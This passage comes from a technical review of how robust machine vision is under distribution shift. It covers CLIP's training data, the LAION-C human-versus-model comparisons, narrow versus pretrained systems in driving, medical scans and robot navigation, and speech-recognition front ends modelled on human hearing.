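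Varied captioned images could make such a model robust without any built-in knowledge of weather or light. On the web, the word "dog" accompanies studio portraits, cartoons, blurred phone pictures and dogs half buried in snow. The image encoder lowers its loss by placing all of these near captions about dogs, so features that work only on sharp photographs are of limited use. Radford and colleagues distorted the training images only by random cropping, so CLIP's robustness to noise or snow can't come from training on artificial noise or snow. Training doesn't reward the encoder for ignoring conditions altogether, however, because a caption may also mention the snow.

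CLIP is modular in a limited sense, because its image encoder and text encoder interact only through their output vectors during classification. But a single undivided network does all the visual processing.

### The results of 2021

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts from Taori's study, which include sketches, artistic renditions and objects in odd poses. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on these as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under the shifts by up to 75%. When they fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under the shifts fell slightly, so the gain in effective robustness almost disappeared.

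Some of CLIP's original gain in robustness may come from using ImageNet as the ordinary test, which favours models trained on other data. The training data is still the most common explanation. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out the number of images, the captions and the loss function as main causes, and finds that changing which images the model trained on made a substantial difference.

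In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared such models with 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials on 17 sets of unusual images. Most sets contained artificially distorted images, and the rest contained sketches, silhouettes and similar pictures. The best models matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets. More training data produced the largest improvement, and even networks of a standard design improved greatly when trained on 940 million images. But people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. Geirhos and colleagues chose this limit to make the comparison fair to networks that process each image in a single pass, and they acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

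Models with accuracy similar to people's did not always make similar mistakes. On five of the sets, including sketches and silhouettes, more accurate models also made more human-like errors, but on the other 12 the gap in error consistency remained large. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, beat people by a wide margin in overall accuracy but had poor error consistency with them. CLIP came closer to people on both measures.

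Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why CLIP was different. Training a ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP did not make it more robust, and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's loss did surprisingly badly, so neither the labels nor the loss was enough alone. Klein and colleagues found wide margins of error in measurements of error consistency, so CLIP's exact rank on that measure means little.

### Test conditions in the training data

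ImageNet-Sketch may not be an out-of-distribution test for CLIP, because the web is full of sketches. Radford and colleagues looked for test images that also appeared in CLIP's training data. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points. This check would catch a copy of a particular test sketch, but not millions of other sketches in the training data.

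Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter check in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. A CLIP model correctly classified up to 69% of test sketches that had a near-duplicate in LAION, and 35% of those without a close counterpart.

To see whether close matches explained CLIP's robustness, they removed them and trained the model again. For each test image t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image x that was closer to t:

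delete x if s(t, x) > the largest s(t, z) over all ImageNet images z

Here s is the cosine between two images' vectors from an existing CLIP model. After the deletion, no image in the web data was closer to a test sketch than that sketch's closest ImageNet image.

The full training set contained about 200 million web images plus ImageNet, and removing close matches to the test images cut 8.3 million. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8% when it was trained on the reduced set. The usual trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% for a model with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

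A year later, a team again led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan removed the whole style instead. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, they labelled 19,000 web images as natural, ambiguous or renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics). They trained classifiers on most of these labels, then used the classifiers to sort the rest of the 200 million images and produce a set of 57 million natural ones. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, such as photographs in sets meant to contain drawings.

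| Training images for CLIP (57 million each) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when they were removed from its training data, but lost none on natural images. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions restored the accuracy (last row), which helps to rule out other damage to the data from the selection. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images. The researchers expect it to persist in larger sets, but they had no larger clean set to test this.

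The images that the first study left in its training data could explain why the two results seem to conflict. According to the second study's classifiers, at least 6.4% of those images, or more than ten million, were still renditions. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the 2023 rule deleted the most similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, boats and teapots. The model could learn what sketches look like from these and what dogs look like from photographs. A sketch of a dog was then a new combination of familiar factors. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility in the 2023 paper but did not test it.

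On this reading, varied data can provide some of what the designers of separate modules for category and viewpoint wanted. A general model still needs to train on sketches of some objects, though perhaps not of every object. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Comparative Vision Science* similarly summarizes its researchers' work, concluding that these models don't rely only on similar examples but still need exposure to the right kinds of image.

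Training on photographs helped somewhat with renditions, since 17.8% is far above chance. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But both studies concern visual style, and neither removed weather from the training data. If snow works the same way as style, CLIP can recognise a dog in snow partly because it was trained on images of many other things in snow.

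### LAION-C's six distortions

Researchers can invent test conditions that the web is unlikely to contain, instead of removing familiar conditions from the training data. Li and colleagues did this for LAION-C, a benchmark that applies six distortions, each at five strengths, to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The photographs cover 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat, chair and tool. They set the strengths so that the weakest had almost no effect on recognition and the strongest reduced either people or a standard vision transformer to guessing.

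- **Mosaic** replaces small tiles of the photograph with other photographs of similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, roughly vertical strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts rectangular pieces sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares of a 14-by-14 grid much brighter and darker.
- **Geometric shapes** scatters up to 1,000 circles, stars and squares over the picture.
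- **Stickers** does the same with up to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.

The researchers tested 58 vision models, most of them pretrained on large datasets, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2024 that handle images and text. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person viewed 600 pictures for 2.5 seconds apiece and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, for a total of 11,400 trials. Detailed results are available for 16 of the vision models and both commercial ones, and the best of these 18 are shown here, averaged over the five strengths:

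| Distortion | ResNet-50 | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

People stayed ahead of the models on mosaics, matched the best model on glitched pictures, and beat every model on vertical lines at the highest strength. These three distortions break up the whole picture, so a viewer has to piece the object together from poor fragments. The models' large leads were on pictures with uneven brightness and objects hidden behind clutter. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet did far worse than the average person on all six distortions.

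Training on more web data did not guarantee a higher score. EVA and EVA-02 had the highest overall scores and trained directly on about 30 million and 38 million images, though the features they learned to predict came from models trained on images with text. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on an enlarged version of ImageNet averaged 47.1%, while another of similar size, pretrained on about two billion web images, averaged 36.4%. The second model cuts images into larger patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

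### How unfamiliar were the distortions?

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. One is that they easily found images like those in ImageNet-C when they searched LAION.

Second, large models stay accurate on ImageNet-C, usually near or above 60% even though it has 1,000 classes, but their accuracy on LAION-C drops steeply as the distortions grow stronger. This is weak evidence that the LAION-C distortions are unfamiliar to the models, because a distortion can also lower accuracy by destroying information in the image.

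The third piece of evidence is FID, a distance that compares the averages and spread of two collections of image features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim, although a stronger distortion may increase the distance even if it is not new.

Fine-tuning helps show whether the distortions removed the information needed to recognise objects. Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION and fine-tuned it on 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. On vertical lines at the highest strength, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Much of the information needed to recognise the objects had therefore survived, but the pretrained model had not learned to use it. These gains are not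 evidence of good generalisation, because the fine-tuned model had been trained on the distortions.

These results make it likely that the models had little experience with these exact distortions at these strengths, but don't prove that they had none. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are established styles on the web, and nobody removed them from the training data the way Mayilvahanan's team removed drawings. The training method may also have helped with hidden objects. EVA learned by filling in missing patches of images, which is a kind of practice for seeing past clutter, and Li and colleagues suggest this may explain its results.

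### Best model against best person

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The table supports this for most of the distortions, but the comparison is narrower than their conclusion suggests.

Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so each "best person" in the table is the best of about six people, and the overall score of 55.2% combines different individuals. The "best model" score also combines different models, chosen from a larger group. Choosing the best model for each distortion doesn't fully explain the result, because a single model, EVA-02, beat the best person on four distortions and came within half a point on glitched pictures. The best model beat the average person on all six distortions, but only four of the 18 models did so on mosaics and only two on glitched pictures.

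The time limit matters less than in the 2021 study, because 2.5 seconds is enough for several glances. It still prevents the slower examination that a person might give a picture covered in stars, and participants could not move closer or look from another side. They were also at a disadvantage because all 16 vision models had trained on ImageNet, the source of the test photographs, and so had learned how its photographers tend to frame a fish or a clock. People had two short practice blocks, with different distortions. GPT-4o, which worked from a short written description of the categories, averaged 54.1%, above the average person (47.0%) but slightly below the combined best.

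The task was also coarse, with only 16 categories. A patch of sea may be enough to tell a boat from a chair, but it wouldn't help tell a ferry from a trawler. The experiment shows that the best models have caught up with people at sorting distorted photographs into broad categories after a short look. That is a large change from the ImageNet era, but it falls far short of showing that machine vision is as robust as human vision in general.

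### Equal accuracy by different means

On LAION-C, the models' error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models work differently from people, but two features of the experiment limit what this range can show.

No two people saw the same picture, so there is no figure for how consistently people agree with each other. Large differences in accuracy also force the measure down. On the luminance checkerboard, the best model scored 98.6% and people averaged 53.1%. They could agree on at most 54.5% of pictures, and chance alone would produce 53.0%. Their highest possible error consistency is therefore

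κ = (0.545 − 0.530) ÷ (1 − 0.530) = 0.03

even if the model's few mistakes were all mistakes that people made too.

The 2021 experiments avoid the first problem, because several people saw each picture. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed those data and compared conditions by their difficulty for people:

difficulty = (mean score on distorted images − mean score on clean images) ÷ spread of scores on clean images

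The score is the logit of a person's accuracy p, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), so a more negative score means a harder condition. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did not do significantly better than guessing, so those conditions provide little information about human recognition. In the others, models that learn from images and text most consistently came closest to matching human errors, but no model's errors agreed with a person's nearly as closely as two people's errors agreed with each other. This is better evidence that the difference is real, though it relies on the same human responses as the original study.

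Li and colleagues suspect that the models use the background instead, but they didn't test this directly by, for example, replacing the backgrounds. At their highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, but enough water or grass may still show between them for a model to guess the category. Some mistakes also look very unlike human ones. GPT-4o called a lightly glitched chair a tool, and Gemini mistook a fish in one of the mildest mosaics for a dog. The models may have trouble with overall form, which would fit the finding that large models often miss shapes made up of other objects.

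Another model, BEiT-v2, handled one kind of obstruction well but did poorly on a closely related one. Its larger version scored 43.8% on stickers, well above the best person's 35.7%, but only 11.8% on geometric shapes, which cover about as much of the object. Guessing would give 6.25%. People scored 29.1% on stickers and 34.3% on shapes. A model's high accuracy in one unfamiliar condition therefore may not carry over to the next, even when the two are similar.

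Li and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that the best models now combine many cues and no longer fail when one disappears. EVA's high scores on both kinds of clutter partly support this. But human accuracy is a useful guide to performance in new conditions because people have already coped with a great many of them, and that record isn't evidence about a model that reaches the same score in another way. A model that relies on water to recognise boats may fail on a boat on a trailer in a snowy street, which any person would recognise immediately.

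Differences between human and model mistakes can also be useful. If a person and a model are each right 80% of the time and err independently, both will be wrong on only 4% of pictures. A system could use this by flagging pictures for a human check when the two disagree, provided someone has measured how independent their errors are in the conditions where it will be used.

### Ordinary damage and newer models

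Familiar kinds of image damage still affect general models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested four CLIP models and two versions of DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million images without captions. They measured how far each of nine common changes, including JPEG compression, fog, frost and Gaussian noise, moved a model's vector for an image.

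Their measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the vectors of all the altered versions of one image. Every vector has length 1, so the radius ranges from 0, when the alterations don't change the vector, to 1, when the vectors spread evenly in all directions. Comparing only the two most distant vectors would understate some failures. For example, three vectors spaced evenly around a circle have the maximum radius of 1, but a score based on the largest angle between two of them is only 0.75 out of 1.

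Liu and colleagues found that all six models were generally not robust by this standard, and that vision transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar size trained in the same way. A vector can move a long way without changing the model's answer, so the effect on accuracy is more useful. Glass blur, which makes a photograph look as if it was taken through frosted glass, lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. This isn't directly comparable with ResNet-50's much larger loss in heavy snow, because the training images and the strength of the damage both differ. Further training that pulled the vectors of altered images together reduced the models' sensitivity without making them less useful for other tasks.

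The LAION-C scores probably understate what current models can do, because the models tested belong to an earlier generation. CLIP dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023, and developers have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro several times. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for models that combine vision and language. The problem of testing such models on conditions already familiar from training is likely to grow, since LAION-C has been public since 2025 and its pictures, or imitations of them, may already be in training data.

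## Narrow vision systems compared with general pretrained models

Developers who need a vision system for one task can train a narrow model from scratch or start with a general pretrained model. The general model may need only instructions. More often, developers freeze its weights and train a small network on the features it produces, or fine-tune it by continuing its training on examples of the task. Both methods produce a narrow system that builds on general training, so many of the comparisons below are between two narrow systems that were trained differently.

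### Driving with frozen features

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, compared these approaches in a driving simulator built from recordings of real drives. The tests were closed-loop, so a network's steering determined where the car went and what its camera captured next. A run could end early, for example because of a crash, and counted as a success if it lasted the full 200 steps, or just under seven seconds at 30 frames a second.

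The networks in the main comparison trained on 14 drives through the countryside on dry summer days. The tests changed up to three of five factors: scene (countryside or city), season, weather, time of day, and whether the car met other cars or animals. On average across the changed conditions, a simple fully connected network succeeded in 36.9% of runs, a CNN in 40.4% and a small vision transformer in 57.2%.

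Mallak and Maalouf then gave the small transformer frozen features from a general model instead of raw pixels. Success rose to 84.0% with DINO, 86.4% with CLIP, and 88.5% with BLIP-2. DINO learned from images without captions, and BLIP-2 links an image encoder to a language model.

| Driving network | Familiar conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
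| Vision transformer | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

All three scored 100% in familiar conditions, so a developer who tested only there would have had no reason to prefer one. But systems with the same perfect score can still differ in skill, and the network with BLIP-2 features may simply drive better everywhere. In that case, some of its advantage under shift isn't robustness as Taori and colleagues define it.

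Success also varied widely between conditions. With BLIP-2 features, the car completed 99.1% of runs on snowy winter roads in the countryside, although the driving data contained neither snow nor winter. It completed only 60.6% in a city on a dry summer day, a single change from the training conditions. Success was higher at three changes than at two because the three-change tests happened to include fewer of these daytime city runs. Adding night drives in the countryside to the training data raised success in the daytime city to 70.1% and lowered it in the original conditions to 98.3%. Even the best average success rate, 88.5%, amounts to roughly one failure per minute of driving.

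More driving data helped much less than pretrained features. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from using 14 training drives instead of 5, but the season also changed, from spring to summer. The same transformer scored 52.4% with five summer drives, so the extra drives probably account for about 5 of those points. Pretrained features added 27 to 31 points with no extra driving data.

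The pretrained features also made the system slower. Processing an image took about 17 milliseconds with the plain transformer, about 40 with DINO and about 67 with CLIP, while a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds. BLIP-2 took 2.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. DINO's features were 4.5 points less successful, but their speed makes them a much more realistic choice for a moving car.

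### Fine-tuning for medical scans

Radiologists often need the exact outline of an organ or tumour in a 3D scan. The usual measure of a program's outline is the Dice score, which compares the set A of voxels (3D pixels) that the program marked with the set B that an expert marked:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| ÷ (|A| + |B|)

If the program marks 800 voxels, the expert marks 1,000, and 720 are in both sets, the score is 1,440 ÷ 1,800 = 0.80, or 80 points, where 100 is a perfect match.

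The leading narrow system, nnU-Net, adjusts the design of a CNN to each new collection of scans and trains it from scratch. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained a CNN and a vision transformer on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. They hid most of each scan and trained the networks to fill in the missing parts, which requires no expert labels. These networks are general only within radiology, and the researchers fine-tuned them separately for each outlining task.

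To test robustness, they fine-tuned on one collection of scans and tested on another from a different source, with different scanners, procedures and patients. These are the average Dice scores over seven such pairs, with two earlier pretrained models, Merlin and CURIA, for comparison:

| Model | Familiar source | New source | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation CNN | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |
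| Merlin | 81.4 | 70.5 | 86.7% |
| Trained from scratch | about 80.5 | 70.4 | 87.4% |
| CURIA | 71.7 | 62.7 | 87.5% |

On new sources, nnFoundation beat training from scratch by 4.5 points, but it was already about 4 points ahead on familiar ones. (The familiar-source score for training from scratch is calculated from its other two figures.) Pretraining made the outlines better on both kinds of source, but only slightly reduced the drop in score from familiar to new sources, from about 10 points to 9.5. The higher score is what matters to a hospital with a new scanner, but it is weak evidence that pretraining gives special protection against change.

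The new sources may also be closer to nnFoundation's pretraining data than to the training data of a network trained from scratch. Harsy and colleagues removed copies of the test scans from the pretraining data, but its 125 sources may well include scanners and patients similar to those in the test data.

Pretraining on scans doesn't guarantee an advantage. On scans from new sources, Merlin did no better than a model trained from scratch, and CURIA did much worse. In ordinary tests on 34 collections, none of the earlier pretrained models beat nnU-Net, but the nnFoundation CNN beat it by an average of 1.9 points.

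Differences this small could come from a lucky choice of test data. Harsy and colleagues therefore use the paired bootstrap, which redraws the results at random, with repeats, and recalculates the difference between two models each time. The middle 95% of these differences form the 95% confidence interval, and the researchers count one model as better only if the whole interval lies above zero. Their transformer had the best average rank for classifying scans across eight collections, but the intervals did not show that it was better than the next three models.

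### Separating pretraining from architecture

Harsy and colleagues' results for the pancreas separate the effects of pretraining and architecture unusually well. These scans have much finer detail in some directions than in others, which suits some network designs badly. The researchers tried a fixed design and one adapted to the scans, each with and without pretraining:

| Dice score on pancreas scans | From scratch | Pretrained |
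|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Adapted design | 63.7 | 67.0 |

Pretraining added 5.3 points to the fixed design and 3.3 to the adapted one. Adapting the design added 7.2 points without pretraining and 5.2 with it. A narrow system with the adapted design therefore beat a pretrained network with the fixed design, and a pretrained network with the adapted design did best. The researchers chose this example because the fixed design was a severe mismatch. Across all 34 collections, adapting the pretrained network's design added an average of only 1.2 points.

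The effect of the same pretraining can also depend on the architecture. In classifying whole scans, it improved the transformer's average score by 8.3 points but made the CNN worse than the same network trained from scratch. Harsy and colleagues suggest that filling in missing parts teaches a CNN about local detail, which is more useful for drawing outlines than for classifying a whole scan.

The driving study separates the two effects less completely. Without pretraining, replacing the CNN with a transformer raised success by about 17 points, an effect of architecture. Adding a large pretrained network raised success by a further 27 to 31 points, but Mallak and Maalouf tested its features only with a small transformer. Running the same large network with random weights would show how much of this gain comes from pretraining, and training a CNN on the pretrained features would show whether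 the small transformer still matters.

A test with real robots gives less reason to expect a transformer to be more robust. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained navigation models on a tracked robot and a four-legged one. Each model receives photographs taken along a route and has to steer the robot to the place in the last photograph, using only the robot's camera. All five models are general in that their developers trained them for many places and robots, so the test compares architectures rather than narrow and general systems.

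The simplest model, GNM, did best on a 19-metre route through a snowy car park, stopping an average of 1.1 metres from the goal. NaviBridger, which uses a more elaborate method borrowed from image generators, stopped 4.8 metres away. ViNT, a transformer, stopped 10.0 metres away, and NoMaD, which extends ViNT, stopped 10.8 metres away. In every run, all four models signalled that they had arrived.

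But ViNT did slightly better than GNM in a corridor when the researchers added blur or sun glare to the route photographs. It stopped 0.30 metres from the goal with blur and 0.21 metres with glare, compared with 0.62 and 0.40 for GNM. On a longer route through an office, ViNT collided in one run out of ten and GNM in five. There were only three runs per model in the snow and in each corridor test, too few to rank the models, but the results do show that a more complex architecture didn't reliably make navigation more robust. GNM was trained on 70 hours of data and ViNT on 80, and Guerrier and colleagues suspect that the more complex models need far more.

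### General models that follow instructions

Multimodal models, which handle images and text, can attempt a visual task without further training. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and similar models with specialist vision systems on standard tasks. Most of the multimodal models could only answer in words, so the researchers broke each task into questions. To locate a sheep, for example, they divided the image into nine parts, asked the model which parts contained some of the sheep, discarded the rest and repeated this on what remained.

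GPT-4o scored 60.6% on finding objects with this nine-part procedure, and 17.7% when the researchers simply asked for coordinates. The specialist, Co-DETR, scored 91.3%, and still scored 90.1% when the researchers put its answers through the same procedure, so the procedure explains little of the gap on this measure. The gap was wider for geometry. Asked which of two regions was further from the camera, GPT-4o was right 70.6% of the time, specialists about 93%, and a model shown a blank image 54.2%.

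Ramachandran and colleagues also tested classification on altered images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 62.5% on corrupted ones, while a large open version of CLIP fell from 84.4% to 67.0%. Both kept about four-fifths of their accuracy, so GPT-4o's broader abilities gave it no clear advantage in robustness. The specialist, a large pretrained transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, beat the open CLIP by 6.6 percentage points on ordinary photographs but by only 1.0 on sketches. The two models differ in more than fine-tuning, but this pattern is consistent with Radford and colleagues' finding that fitting CLIP to ImageNet improved its accuracy on ImageNet but not on datasets with natural distribution shifts.

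Some of the gap between general and specialist models arose because the general models had to answer in words. *DenseMLLM* (2026) describes a multimodal model trained to label an image's pixels directly. The model scored 54.2 on ADE20K, a standard test of dividing scenes into labelled regions, compared with 47.8 for another general vision model.

By September 2026, general models led on some of these tasks. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and five other general models on 34 visual abilities. Astra had the best result of the six on every task in this table:

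| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects in an image | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Outlining objects through a video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Locating the joints of a body | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Restoring damaged images (decibels) | 17.7 | 30.7 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |

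The tests and specialists differ from those in the 2025 study, so the two studies don't measure progress on the same scale. Rasheed and colleagues also use earlier general models as the reference for some abilities not shown here, and beating those models doesn't show how a model compares with specialists.

General models still trail specialist models on tasks that require exact output. In image restoration, a gap of 13 decibels means the squared error is about 20 times larger. Astra, working with an image generator, brightened a dark photograph of a bowling alley convincingly but turned four pins into five. It also found cell nuclei accurately on pathology slides but had trouble telling their types apart. Satellite images and pathology slides may be rare in a general model's training data, whereas developers trained the specialist models on such images for these tasks.

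### Photographs, paintings and manga

Rasheed's study doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when conditions change. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, come closer to doing so. They asked image generators to paint a described object white and everything else black, and compared the results with those of specialist segmentation systems on photographs, paintings and manga. The score is the area that the system's outline shares with the correct one, divided by the area that the two cover together, averaged over 500 images of each kind:

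| System | Photographs | Paintings | Manga |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMTok (specialist) | 79.4 | 75.5 | 14.5 |
| SAM 3 with a 32-billion-weight language model (specialist) | 76.1 | 63.0 | 18.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro (general) | 70.7 | 81.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 (general) | 56.3 | 64.1 | 28.4 |
| Seedream-5.0 (general) | 22.9 | 33.9 | 13.9 |

The specialists scored highest on photographs, and SAMTok had trained on that collection. On manga, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored three times as high as the better specialist. The collections have different images and descriptions, so style alone doesn't explain the change in scores between columns, but the models can be compared fairly within each column.

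Being a general image generator did not guarantee good results, since Seedream-5.0 did worse than both specialists on all three kinds of image. Nano Banana Pro's developers don't disclose its training data. The data probably includes manga, but Di and colleagues argue that it is unlikely to include many manga pictures with objects already outlined. If so, the model combined a familiar style with a task it had learned mainly from other images, much as CLIP seems to do with sketches.

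Broad training had a similar advantage in a counting test with widely varied objects. The specialist model's counts were off by an average of 16.7 objects, compared with 4.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model. Di and colleagues attribute the gap to the many unusual kinds of object in the test, which the specialist's training didn't cover.

### Labels and running costs

Pretraining saves the most expert work when labels are scarce. With ten labelled scans per task, it improved Harsy and colleagues' outlines by an average of 3 Dice points. It also shortened later training, as their CNN reached 99.2% of its full performance with 15% of the usual fine-tuning and still beat networks trained from scratch for the full time. Pretraining that CNN took about 500 GPU-hours on high-end chips, and one pretrained network can serve many hospitals and tasks.

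Specialist models often need less computing time and memory per image than general ones. In Di and colleagues' tests, a specialist depth estimator processed 828 images a minute on one graphics processor, using 3.5 gigabytes of memory. Qwen-Edit, a general image generator, processed 1.5 images a minute and used 62 gigabytes. It was more accurate than the specialist on two of the four depth tests, but its developers had included depth examples in its training. For a factory camera that inspects the same part all day, a speed difference of more than 500 to 1 probably matters more than the ability to handle other kinds of images, such as manga.

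General models can spend more computation on difficult tasks, but the benefit varies. In Rasheed and colleagues' tests, letting Astra reason for longer raised its 3D object detection to the specialist's level, but longer reasoning sometimes cost up to 13 times as much for only a small improvement. Giving it software tools typically raised the cost by 4% to 20%. Such tools can include specialist vision systems, such as a depth estimator that supplies distances for a question about a scene, or a segmentation model that marks objects for the general model to count.

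Such a combination is modular in the sense used here, because the specialist model passes on only its result. It also needs a way to identify inputs that the specialist can't handle reliably. If a segmentation model trained on photographs returns a bad outline of a manga character, the general model has to detect the error from the original picture.

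## Speech recognisers modelled on human hearing

A digital recording of speech is a list of air-pressure readings, usually 16,000 per second. Most speech recognisers turn this list into a picture of frequencies over time before the main network processes it. Researchers can make this step resemble the ear more or less closely without changing the rest of the recogniser, much as others put a model of the retina in front of an ordinary image classifier.

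### The log-mel spectrogram

The usual front end, the log-mel spectrogram, is already a rough copy of hearing. Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR*, describe the version in Whisper, a general speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio. It cuts the sound into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds. A Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency in a frame, and 80 triangular filters then add up the power of neighbouring frequencies. The filters' centres are equally spaced on the mel scale, which roughly follows how people judge pitch:

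mel(f) = 2595 × log10(1 + f ÷ 700)

A step of 100 Hz covers 64 mels at 1,000 Hz but only 15 at 7,000 Hz, so the filters are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. If X(k) is the Fourier transform at frequency k and H_n(k) is the weight that filter n gives to that frequency, the output is

log-mel_n = log( sum over k of H_n(k) × |X(k)|² )

The logarithm imitates loudness, because a tenfold rise in power always adds the same amount.

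Suppose one frame contains a 96-decibel component at 1,000 Hz and a 75-decibel component at 1,165 Hz. Ten decibels is a tenfold change in power, so the first has about 126 times the power of the second. The components are 104 mels apart, and the centres of neighbouring filters are about 35 mels apart, so each component falls mainly in its own filters and the log-mel spectrogram shows both.

### Closer copies of the ear

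**Gammatone filters** imitate the cochlea's membrane, where each point rings briefly after a click. *Recognition of auditory objects from continuous and ultra-sparse spike streams* (2026), which deals with birdsong, gives the standard formula for a point tuned to frequency f:

g(t) = t³ × exp(−2πbt) × cos(2πft), times a constant

The t³ factor makes the ringing build up, and the exponential makes it die away. The bandwidth b grows with f. A gammatone filter still responds to frequencies well away from its centre, where a mel triangle has already dropped to zero. With the bandwidths usually assumed for human ears, the filter centred on 1,165 Hz weakens the strong component at 1,000 Hz by only about 13 decibels, so that component comes out at about 83 decibels and masks the weaker one.

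In *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, Shah and Raj (2024) scaled each gammatone filter so that its weights add up to 1, and replaced the logarithm with a cube root. The cube root matters most in near-silent channels, where it greatly reduces the effect of faint noise. When power doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, its logarithm rises as much as when it doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, but its cube root rises by only 0.03 in the first case, compared with 2.6 in the second.

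**Frequency masking** is the effect by which a loud sound makes a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible. MP3 compression exploits it. Shah and Raj's FreqMask features imitate it by deleting every frequency that falls below a calculated threshold. Positions are in Bark, a scale on which one unit is roughly the width of one of the ear's filters. A sound with a level of L decibels (above 40) at position b sets the following thresholds at a distance of d Bark:

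threshold above it = L − 6.025 − 0.275b − [27 − 0.37 × (L − 40)] × d

threshold below it = L − 6.025 − 0.275b − 27 × d

Shah and Raj print the slopes with the opposite sign, which would make masking grow with distance in frequency. The strong component at 1,000 Hz lies at 8.5 Bark, and the weaker one at 1,165 Hz is one Bark higher. The threshold there is 96 − 8.4 − 6.3, or about 81 decibels, so the program deletes the weaker component, which is at 75 decibels. If the weaker component were at 850 Hz, one Bark below the strong one, the threshold would be only about 61 decibels and the program would keep it, because loud sounds mask higher frequencies much better than lower ones.

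**Power-normalised coefficients**, which Chanwoo Kim and Richard Stern published in 2016, copy effects that unfold over time. They estimate the steady background in each gammatone channel and subtract it. They also imitate the way a loud sound hides a softer one that follows it. If Q is the power left in a channel and Q_peak is its recent peak,

output = Q if Q ≥ 0.85 × Q_peak, and otherwise μ × Q_peak

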